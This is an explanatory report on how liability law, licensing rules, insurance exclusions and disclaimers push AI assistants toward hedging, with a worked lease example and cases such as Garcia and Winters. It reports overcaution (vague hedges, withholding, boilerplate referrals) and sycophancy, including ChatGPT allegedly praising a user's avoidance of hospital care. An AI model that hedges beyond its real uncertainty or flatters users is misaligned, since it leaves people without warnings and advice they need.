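# How liability law and disclaimers affect the candor of AI advice

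## What counts as candid advice, and which laws bear on it?

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they would once have put to a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant. Those professionals work under laws meant to protect the people they advise. A patient can sue a careless doctor, a state can stop an unlicensed one from practicing, and a regulator can act against a clinic that lies in its advertising. AI companies face versions of the same laws, though courts have settled little about how they apply. The companies have responded with disclaimers, statements in the answer, on the screen or in the terms of service that limit responsibility for the answer. Legal pressure can make an adviser more careful, but it can also make the adviser less frank, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened.

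Many people ask AI for advice about health, legal problems and money. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, from the British legal charity JUSTICE (2026), found that 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute used chatbots. *Gallup Poll Finds Some Turning to AI For Financial Guidance* (Morga, 2026) reported that about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI.

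### One question, three advisers

Suppose a woman's left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight two days ago, and she asks whether she should worry.

A doctor will start by asking her whether it is one leg or both, whether she has had a blood clot before, and whether she is short of breath. Then the doctor will look at the leg and perhaps order a scan. Much of the value lies in the questions, because they bring out facts the patient would not have thought to mention.

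When someone with a sore calf uses a traditional search engine, she gets a ranked list of pages that other people wrote for anyone with that problem, and she has to decide which of them describes her. But Google now puts machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its links, and 60% of US adults read them, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026).

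An assistant writes her a single reply about her leg and her flight. It reads like the opinion of someone who has considered her case, but it is based on whatever she happened to type. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its model, Claude, in its consumer apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes an instruction to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, whereas a doctor usually asks questions before giving an opinion.

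*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots did better alone than when people used them for advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose what to do. Some participants used a chatbot, while the control group used any source they liked, such as an ordinary internet search (Scimex, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*). Alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In 30 conversations the researchers reviewed, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models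 sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what assistants can do at the end of 2026. The problem of incomplete questions is less likely to have gone away, because it starts with the person asking. If the woman doesn't mention her flight, even an excellent assistant may give her a sensible answer about muscle strain unless it asks for more details.

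### What candor is

Candor means telling people what they need to know and the adviser has good reason to believe, including unwelcome facts and real uncertainty. A candid adviser might tell the woman that a strained muscle is possible, but that swelling in one leg after a long flight can also mean a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs. Nobody can rule out a clot from a description, the adviser might add, so she should have someone examine the leg today.

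Candor differs from accuracy. A doctor who examines the woman's leg properly, sees no sign of a clot and tells her so has been candid, even if a clot later turns up. A statement can also be accurate without being candid. Most calf pain does come from the muscles, but telling her only that would be dangerously misleading, because she also needed to hear that it could be a clot.

Bluntness is a matter of manner. An adviser can mention the clot gently, or can be thoroughly rude and never mention it.

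Confidence is the most likely of the three to cause confusion, because people tend to hear a firm answer as a frank one. Candor requires only as much firmness as the evidence supports, and that can vary within a single reply. When working alone, the models that Bean and colleagues tested named the right condition about 95% of the time but picked the right course of action little more than half the time. A candid reply from one of them would therefore have been firm about what the condition probably was and openly doubtful about what to do next.

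Bad advice can cause harm in two ways. An error of commission is saying something wrong or dangerous, such as telling the woman to run it off. An error of omission is leaving out something the person needed to know, such as the possibility of a clot. Anyone reading the transcript can see the tip about running, but it takes some medical knowledge to notice that clots were never mentioned.

### Four departures from candor

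Assistants can fall short of candor in at least four ways, and the same question about the calf can illustrate them all.

- Unwarranted hedging. To hedge is to weaken, qualify or withhold an answer by more than the adviser's actual uncertainty warrants. "Calf pain has many causes, some minor and some serious, and it is difficult to say which applies" contains nothing false. But the flight and the one-sided swelling make it a good deal less difficult than that.
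- Withholding, which is hedging taken to its limit. The assistant declines to discuss medical matters, or it discusses stretching and hydration and drops the clot without a word. An open refusal at least lets her know to ask elsewhere.
- Boilerplate, meaning standard wording repeated whatever the facts of the case. "I am not a doctor. Please consult a healthcare professional" would have appeared under a question about a hangnail too, so it gives her no information about her leg.
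- Agreement. She writes that it is surely just a strain and that she has a race on Saturday, and the assistant wishes her luck. Researchers call the general tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy.

Referring someone to a professional can be candid advice if the referral depends on the facts and comes with its reason. "See a doctor today, because swelling in one leg after a flight can mean a clot" may be the most useful sentence an assistant could write to someone with that symptom. A bare "ask your doctor" is especially unhelpful to people who can't afford a doctor or don't have a regular one. When KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, asked people why they used AI tools for health information, 19% said not being able to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular one.

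Hedging is also hard to prove from a single answer, because the definition depends on the adviser's actual uncertainty. The same cautious sentence can be honest when the model's evidence is weak and evasive when it is strong.

### Three bodies of law

Most people think first of liability for harm, where the injured person or the family sues for compensation. The two main routes are negligence and product liability. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take the care the law requires toward someone it could foreseeably harm, and thereby caused the injury. Under product liability, a maker or seller is legally responsible for harm from a defective product. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but in some cases need not prove that anyone was careless. One important kind is the design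 defect, a flaw in how every copy of the product is designed. Plaintiffs often establish it by pointing to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used.

Jasper Wong writes in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* that no English court has ruled authoritatively on whether a chatbot provider owes its users a duty of care for negligent misstatements. He thinks existing Supreme Court decisions suggest that it does, and that the extent of the duty would depend heavily on what the provider told people the chatbot could do. A company that markets an "intelligent assistant" would then have taken on more responsibility than one that markets a toy. A malpractice claim, which a client brings against a professional for careless work, also requires some kind of contract, in effect an agreement to give advice, as the legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis points out in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT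 Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). A notice that the assistant is not a lawyer helps the company deny that it made such an agreement.

Professional licensing laws differ in that they can be enforced even if nobody was hurt. Governments reserve certain work for licensed members of a profession, and doing that work without a license is unauthorized practice. In the United States, state bar associations typically decide who may practice law, as Bloomberg Government notes, and medical boards license doctors. State officials can seek court orders or, in many states, criminal penalties against people who practice without a license. Broadly, the enforcer must prove that the defendant did the reserved work and had no license to do it. The quality of the advice usually doesn't matter. This creates a problem for candor, because a specific and correct answer to a legal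 question may look more like the practice of law than a vague one does. People have long disputed where general information ends and professional advice begins, and Davis remarks that the practice of law is often defined only as whatever lawyers do.

Consumer protection law prohibits deceptive practices, which are statements or omissions by a business that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general bring most of the public cases, and the Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive. Many state laws also let consumers sue, often only if they suffered a loss. A company that advertised expert medical answers but delivered stock phrases could be liable under this law, and so could one whose assistant's confident tone concealed a known weakness. Saying less protects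 a company less obviously here than under the other two bodies of law.

Some professionals also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest, because of their relationship with that person. "There's no AI that is a fiduciary," the financial planner Bobbi Rebell told the Associated Press (2026), adding that an assistant is not asking its users all the questions.

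### Developers, deployers and users

Liability for bad advice depends partly on each party's role. The developer trains the model. The deployer offers it to the public for its own purposes, as when an airline or a bank adds a chatbot to its website. The user asks the question and acts on the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both developers and deployers when people use the companies' own apps, but only developers when another business builds on their models.

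A company that deploys a chatbot can be liable for what it tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a negligent statement by the chatbot on its website, just as it would have been for one on an ordinary web page. Wong gives the award as about 650 Canadian dollars. The purpose of a deployment can also matter. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority says in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that it does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, but that a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The same sentence about pensions, from the same underlying model, could therefore be regulated in one tool and not in another.

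### Where a company can change an answer

A company can adjust how cautious its assistant is at several points between when the model is trained and when someone reads the reply.

Training on human ratings is the deepest influence. Raters compare answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they prefer. If the rating guidelines reward caution on medical questions, or if raters like soothing replies, the model picks up the habit across thousands of topics, and nobody can trace it to a particular sentence.

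Written behavior rules are easier to inspect. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its aims, alongside being useful and preventing serious harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a more specific rule from an earlier version, "Provide information without giving regulated advice." The word "regulated" ties that rule to licensing, which is good evidence that the company had the law in mind, though it does not establish how much the rule changed the answers people received.

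The company then adds instructions at deployment, which engineers call the system prompt. The model receives this text before the user's first message, and the company can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer legal and financial questions with the facts a person needs to decide "rather than confident recommendations", and to note that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor. An earlier, longer version of the instruction had the same two elements. The rule has no exception for easy cases. One person in the JUSTICE research asked a chatbot what to do about a landlord who was claiming the whole deposit. In some such disputes, the law is clear enough to support a firm recommendation, and withholding it would be hedging.

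In the same instructions, Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid naming a mental health diagnosis that the person has not raised. Anthropic gives two reasons: Claude is not a licensed psychiatrist, and it cannot verify what people tell it. The first concerns professional status and the second concerns real uncertainty, and a user could not tell from the reply alone which reason applied. Elsewhere Anthropic advises that if a conversation feels risky, "saying less and giving shorter replies is safer", which treats omission as the lesser danger. That advice appears among rules on child safety and weapons, so it may have little effect on a question about a swollen leg. Anthropic also encourages candor by asking Claude to keep caveats brief and be willing to push back.

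In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared successive versions of the prompt and found signs that Anthropic had left some blocks of instructions out of what it publishes. He also noticed a long new rule against reproducing lyrics. It appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. His inference rests on timing and concerns copyright, not advice, but if he is right, a company can quickly change what its assistant will write in response to a lawsuit.

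Screen notices and terms of service can leave the AI's answer unchanged. A notice is a fixed line near the text box, typically a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. The terms are a contract that mostly settles who bears the consequences. In October 2025 OpenAI's terms barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some lawyers took this for a ban on legal advice and celebrated. OpenAI replied that it had not changed how the model behaves, and Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

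## Why would the risk of a lawsuit make an adviser hedge?

When an assistant answers a question well, most of the benefit goes to the user, and the company earns a little revenue. If the answer is wrong and someone is hurt, the company may have to pay for the whole injury. If a vague answer causes the user to miss out on something valuable, she will often never find out, and a claim over advice she didn't receive is harder to bring. This gives the company a reason to prefer vague answers, even when direct ones would do its users more good.

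### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's costs. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether a clause in her lease lets her move out early. A direct answer is right 95% of the time. If it is right, she saves $1,000, and if it is wrong, she ends up owing $10,000 in rent. On average, a direct answer is worth this much to her:

0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $950 − $500 = +$450

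The assistant could instead hedge by telling her that leases vary and she may want to consult a lawyer. Assume this neither helps nor harms her, so its value is zero.

The company earns $1 for a direct answer and $0.90 for a hedge, because users slightly prefer assistants that answer. It pays for only 5% of harmful errors, since most people who lose money never sue. Its expected liability for a direct answer is still 0.05 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $25, so it would lose $24 on average by answering directly. It therefore hedges, which leaves the company $24.90 better off and the tenant $450 worse off than a direct answer would.

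Now suppose the company also had to pay a fraction of the $950 benefit that the tenant loses when it hedges. Hedging otherwise saves the company $24.90, so it would prefer to answer her if that fraction were above about 2.62% ($24.90 ÷ $950).

| Illustrative case | Value to the tenant | Company's result if it pays for 5% of harmful errors | Company's result if it also pays 5% of lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
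| Direct answer | +$450 | −$24.00 | −$24.00 |
| Hedge | $0 | +$0.90 | −$46.60 |

In the last column, the company does what is best for the tenant, but it loses money either way. It would have to raise its prices or stop taking questions about leases. The tenant would benefit from paying an extra $25 for an answer worth $450, but assistants don't usually charge by the question.

Hedging is sometimes better for the user too. If a wrong answer would cost the tenant more than $19,000, a direct answer would leave her worse off on average. A company that is liable only for errors has a reason to hedge in that case and in the original one.

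### Why advice differs from driving

The standard economic model of liability starts with accidents between strangers. In *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a person who might injure others spends an amount x on care, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of causing a harm h. The best level of care minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h. Someone who must pay for all the harm he causes faces that total, so he chooses the best level. When Shavell adds the choice of how often to engage in the activity, he assumes the benefit goes to the injurer. So a driver who has to pay for accidents still makes the trips that are worth it to him.

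Unlike a driver, an adviser provides a benefit that goes mainly to the client, and the client also bears most of the cost of hedging, the adviser's cheapest precaution. A driver who slows down more than he needs to wastes his own time, but when a company hedges, it loses ten cents and the tenant loses $450. Doctors are similarly tempted to protect themselves at the patient's expense, a practice known as defensive medicine.

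Liability should also encourage companies to make their models more accurate, but the option of hedging weakens that incentive. In the example, even a perfectly accurate assistant would earn the company only ten cents more per answer than one that hedges.

The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat built a model for activities that benefit other people, with doctors as a leading case. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, gives their condition for sound incentives:

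m − qd = b − ph

On the left side, m is what the actor earns from a little more of the activity, and q is the chance of paying damages d. On the right, b is the benefit to others, and p is the chance of causing them harm h. For a direct answer about the lease, compared with a hedge, m is $0.10 and qd is $25, so the left side is −$24.90, while the right side is +$450. Changing the damages alone could make the two sides equal only if the damages were negative, which means somebody would have to pay the company about $450 for each direct answer. Getting the company to choose the direct answer takes much less, as the 2.6% charge showed.

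Hylton likes the framework but doubts that doctors need special treatment. If the price of a service captures its full benefit, then m equals b and ordinary full damages are correct. He knew of no evidence that the price of medical care fails to capture its benefit. His objection applies less to AI advice, because many users pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the provider earns no more from the tenant's question about her lease than from a request for a limerick. Still, people choose a subscription partly for its usefulness on important questions, so the price captures some of the benefit.

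Liability to people who use an assistant for free poses a further problem. *Liability of Experts and the Boundary between Tort and Contract* (Schäfer, 2002) studies experts who give wrong valuations of property and shares. People who never paid for a valuation can profit from it, but if the expert is liable to everyone who relies on it, the paying client bears the cost. Schäfer would extend liability to others only where they or the client pay for the protection, directly or indirectly, and would want it at that price. Free users of an assistant fit this test badly unless subscribers or advertisers are willing to pay for their protection.

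Schäfer also points out that bad financial information often transfers wealth without destroying it. If a buyer pays 100 for land worth 20, the seller gains most of what the buyer loses. Similarly, the tenant's $10,000 goes to her landlord. Making the adviser pay all of it would compensate her but overstate the loss to society, which would encourage too much caution. Nobody gains when a patient dies of a missed blood clot, so this argument for lower damages doesn't apply to medical advice.

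### How sure is sure enough?

An assistant can also decide whether to answer by comparing its confidence with a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule based on such a threshold for tests of language models. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses the number of points stated in the instructions. With a nine-point penalty, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. In general, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) points.

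A wrong answer harms the tenant ten times as much as a right one helps her, so she should want an answer whenever the assistant is more than about 91% sure. For the company, a right answer earns ten cents more than a hedge, while a wrong one costs $500 in expected liability, so it gains from answering only when the assistant is more than 99.98% sure. Between those two thresholds, the company is better off hedging even though the tenant would be better off with an answer.

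Ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, discourage hedging. When a test counts only right answers, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so a model might as well guess. Developers who train for high scores on such tests and also worry about lawsuits could end up with an assistant that guesses confidently at trivia but says little when asked about a lease.

A threshold is only as reliable as the confidence estimate it uses. A common way to spot unreliable answers is to generate several and check whether they agree, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this can miss errors a model makes consistently. A company that can't tell which of its model's confident answers are wrong has a legitimate reason for some extra caution, apart from the law.

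### Negligence, rare lawsuits and competition

The example assumes that the company pays for some errors however careful it was. But in Shavell's model of negligence law, a defendant who meets the standard of care pays nothing, even if someone is hurt. If courts accepted that a careful company would answer the tenant's question at 95% confidence, the company would keep its $1 and have no reason to hedge. Hylton thinks the law already largely makes this adjustment, since courts generally apply negligence when an activity's benefits to others roughly balance its risks to others. *The Domain of Torts*, a law review article, goes further and argues that liability rules already depend on whether the benefit of a harmful activity is private or public.

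This objection holds if courts get the standard right and companies know what it is. A defendant just below the standard can owe for the entire harm, while one just above it owes nothing. Hylton notes that this jump can lead to excessive care, and someone unsure where the standard lies will want to exceed it by a wide margin. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even small errors in applying the standard substantially distort how much care people take, though the errors are equally likely in either direction. In the example, hedging makes financial sense if the company ends up paying for more than one harmful error in 5,000. Legal fees count toward what it pays, including fees in cases it wins. There is so little case law on AI advice that a company can't yet be confident which answers courts would call careful, and in some product liability claims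 care is no defense.

Perhaps far fewer than 5% of harmed users ever collect anything. The tenant would have to discover the error, trace it to the assistant and find a lawyer willing to take a $10,000 case. If the company paid for only one harmful error in 1,000, its expected liability would fall from $25 per answer to 50 cents. The company would still hedge, because a direct answer earns it only ten cents more than a hedged one.

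That ten cents is a guess about competition, and a bigger reward for directness could change the result. If a subscriber is worth $240 a year and the error rate is the original 5%, a hedge would have to drive away more than one in ten of the subscribers who received it before the direct answer earned more, which is hard to believe. At one error in 1,000, it would have to drive away only about one in 480. So rare lawsuits and strong competition could together remove the incentive to hedge, though neither would be enough alone on these numbers. But users who can't tell a hedge from honest doubt may reward whichever assistant sounds surest.

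### Can insurance take the pressure off?

Insurance turns the chance of a large claim into a regular premium, which still includes the expected $25 because premiums have to cover claims. The effect on candor depends on how the insurer sets the price. Hedging saves the company nothing if the premium is the same either way, but the company has a reason to hedge if insurers charge more for assistants that answer directly. A company without enough cover also has to worry about a single claim large enough to ruin it, as well as the average claim.

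The largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. One source said the figure was much lower, and all agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. A year later, Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance had also failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). These worries are mainly about catastrophes and copyright, so they are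 weak evidence of what ordinary bad advice costs developers.

For businesses that deploy someone else's model, the main change has been in standard insurance policies. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that, until recently, these policies often covered AI losses because they didn't exclude them, an arrangement coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Two narrower versions exclude only some of these claims. If a clinic's chatbot told a patient with a blood clot to rest at home, the clinic's general liability policy might no longer cover the resulting claim.

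*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents by April. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states, though this doesn't show how many businesses lost cover. In July, an insurance lawyer said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that nobody yet knew how broadly each insurer would apply the exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November they were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes and so matter more when bad advice costs a client money.

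Many insurance policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

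Insurers have little history of AI losses to use in setting prices, and Lyons notes that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. If a model misreads a common lease clause, it may misread it for every tenant who asks. Such losses are harder to insure because insurance works best when losses are independent, as house fires mostly are.

A blanket insurance exclusion applies no matter how carefully a business designed its assistant. An uninsured clinic or bank would have more reason to tell its chatbot to say less, though nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

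Some insurers are selling cover made for AI. Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, describes a product from the startup Armilla and Lloyd's of London that pays out if a chatbot operates outside defined parameters and causes a financial loss. Such cover could reward accuracy, since the insurer has to define acceptable performance. But if the parameters count only wrong answers, a chatbot could stay within them by hedging.

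## When is a company liable for what its chatbot says or leaves out?

In the lease example, the company hedged because it expected to pay damages for some wrong answers but none for answers it withheld. Courts have not confirmed either expectation for AI assistants. American judges have long refused to hold publishers liable for wrong information in books, even when it nearly killed someone. If the same protection covered AI assistants, their makers would have much less reason to hedge. Plaintiffs want courts to treat assistants as products instead. One scholar argues that a company could owe damages for a warning its assistant left out.

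### Books, newspapers and flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the book's American publisher and lost. Judge Sneed (1991) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. Strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay even if it took every possible care, therefore doesn't apply to a book's ideas and expression.

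His main reason was a worry about candor, though he didn't use the word. He wrote that liability without fault "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories", which he found more disturbing than losing some new products. He also refused to make an exception for how-to books about dangerous activities, because he saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

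The readers also argued that Putnam was negligent because it never checked the book. Sneed held that publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of what they publish, though they can take one on, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine did when it examined a product and gave it a seal of approval. He declined to require a warning that the book might be incomplete, because a publisher would have to check the contents to know what to warn about.

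The readers' best comparison was with aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use one. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a tool. In one of the chart cases he discussed, the defect was that the chart didn't show the highest land near a landing site. So courts may treat a gap in information as a defect when people use that information as a tool. An assistant that looks at a photograph of a mushroom and replies "safe to eat" is arguably closer to the chart than to the book.

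The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result thirty years later. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful skin reaction and sued. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. The advice was a service, which the directive didn't cover, and its inaccuracy was not a flaw in the printed paper. The ruling left the reader free to sue under national rules on fault.

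Both decisions protect direct advice, so they give advisers no reason to hedge, but they also protect careless advice. AI companies can't count on the same protection. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, while an AI company's own model writes every sentence of its answers.

### A chatbot app as a product

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, a companionship app whose chatbots play characters and imitate human mannerisms. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that Conway treated the app as a product so long as the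 defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas or expression within it.

The design defects Garcia alleged included characters with human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, and no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She also let claims proceed against Google as a component maker, because it had allegedly supplied technology and infrastructure for the app. A developer could therefore face a product claim over an app that another company runs.

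The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. They compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. Edwards and colleagues report that she faulted the defendants for not explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. A better explanation might persuade another judge, and the defense would then protect a company from some lawsuits over its chatbot's blunt answers, and probably over its evasive ones too.

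In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones. No appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling, so other judges may follow her reasoning or ignore it.

Judges can easily apply her distinction between design defects and ideas to age checks, because a missing age check is a defect whatever the characters say. Advice is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the sore calf that she has strained a muscle. A defense lawyer would call that statement an idea, like the descriptions in the mushroom guide. The woman's lawyer would answer that it came from a bad design, because the developer trained the model on ratings that favored soothing replies. Both could be right. Almost any wrong answer comes from some training choice, and if that were enough to make it a design defect, the exception for ideas would protect almost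 nothing.

A more useful test for a design fault might be whether the company could fix it without deciding what is true about the subject. If an assistant agrees with whatever the user proposes, or stops mentioning doctors as a conversation gets longer, the same fault could appear in answers about health, leases and taxes, whereas an error about how clots form is confined to one subject. By this test, habitual hedging would also be a design fault, which matters for the argument about omissions below.

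For now, design claims mostly push companies toward safeguards a jury can see, such as refusals, pop-up warnings and limits on long conversations. A plaintiff usually has to describe a safer design, and it is much easier to describe a refusal than a wiser answer.

### Why Section 230 probably doesn't help

For three decades, American internet companies have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Someone who follows a dangerous remedy in a forum post can sue the person who posted it, but usually not the forum. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes the answer seems to fit that definition.

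In *Defensive AI*, Gringras collects the evidence for this reading. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark during a Supreme Court oral argument. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's algorithmic recommendations, even though other people had made the videos. Character Technologies never raised Section 230 as a defense against Garcia. The evidence is strong, but none of it is a ruling on text from a language model. A judge's remark during oral argument is not binding, and recommending a video differs from generating text.

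The law is less clear when an assistant quotes a web page word for word, because someone else wrote that passage. If courts granted immunity only for quotations, companies would have a reason to make assistants quote and link instead of giving their own conclusions. The woman with the sore calf might then get an accurate list of causes from a hospital's website, but no opinion on which is likely after a long flight.

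### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as a manufacturer. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

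The directive applies to free products if a business supplies them commercially, so people who pay nothing for an assistant can sue, which goes further than Schäfer would. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient whose blood clot an assistant dismissed might have a claim, but the tenant who ended up owing $10,000 in rent would not. This fits Schäfer's point about losses that are only transfers. The directive therefore adds much more pressure for caution on questions about health than on questions about leases.

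The directive's explanatory text says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The publisher of an electronic edition of the mushroom guide would therefore be as safe from a product claim as the Austrian newspaper was. An AI assistant is harder to classify because it is software whose whole function is to produce information. If it repeated the horseradish mistake, the company would argue that the faulty sentence was information, and the injured user would argue that software built to answer health questions had malfunctioned. *KRONE* doesn't settle the question, because it was decided under the old directive and concerned a printed newspaper.

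The user's claim looks stronger if the company promoted its assistant for health questions, because courts must consider how the maker presents a product and how people will foreseeably use it. The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

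Under the directive, unlike in negligence, a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care. It could reduce its risk of liability by saying less about health, but only if courts decide that people are not entitled to expect a warning about an obvious danger.

### Two complaints about medical answers

Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026 over ChatGPT's medical advice. No court has tested his allegations, which appear in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

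When Winters asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him when to seek medical attention. He alleges that such referrals became rarer as his conversations grew longer. In June 2025 he began having severe dizzy spells, including one during a sermon. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and that resting in his recliner was the right treatment. It suggested that he would need eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

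In July he mentioned tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT replied that this was very likely minor and "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with massive blood clots in both lungs. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement and thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier symptoms.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT made an error of commission by telling him to stay in the recliner, and an error of omission by failing to mention a clot, the same omission as in the calf example. His lawyers bring eight claims, including design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They list ChatGPT's sycophancy, memory and humanlike manner as defects, much as the plaintiffs do in the coordinated California cases about sycophancy. One paragraph about what consumers expect of a chatbot describes delusions during a mental health crisis, which doesn't match Winters's story.

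Tech Justice Law also asks the court to order "hard-coded refusals for medical treatment and diagnoses inquiries" and an automatic end to conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. It wants OpenAI to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Refusals would have kept ChatGPT from diagnosing dysautonomia, but they could also have kept it from telling Winters that groin pain after weeks in a recliner may mean a clot, the warning he most needed. An open refusal might still have served him better than what he allegedly got, because it would have left him worried enough to see a doctor.

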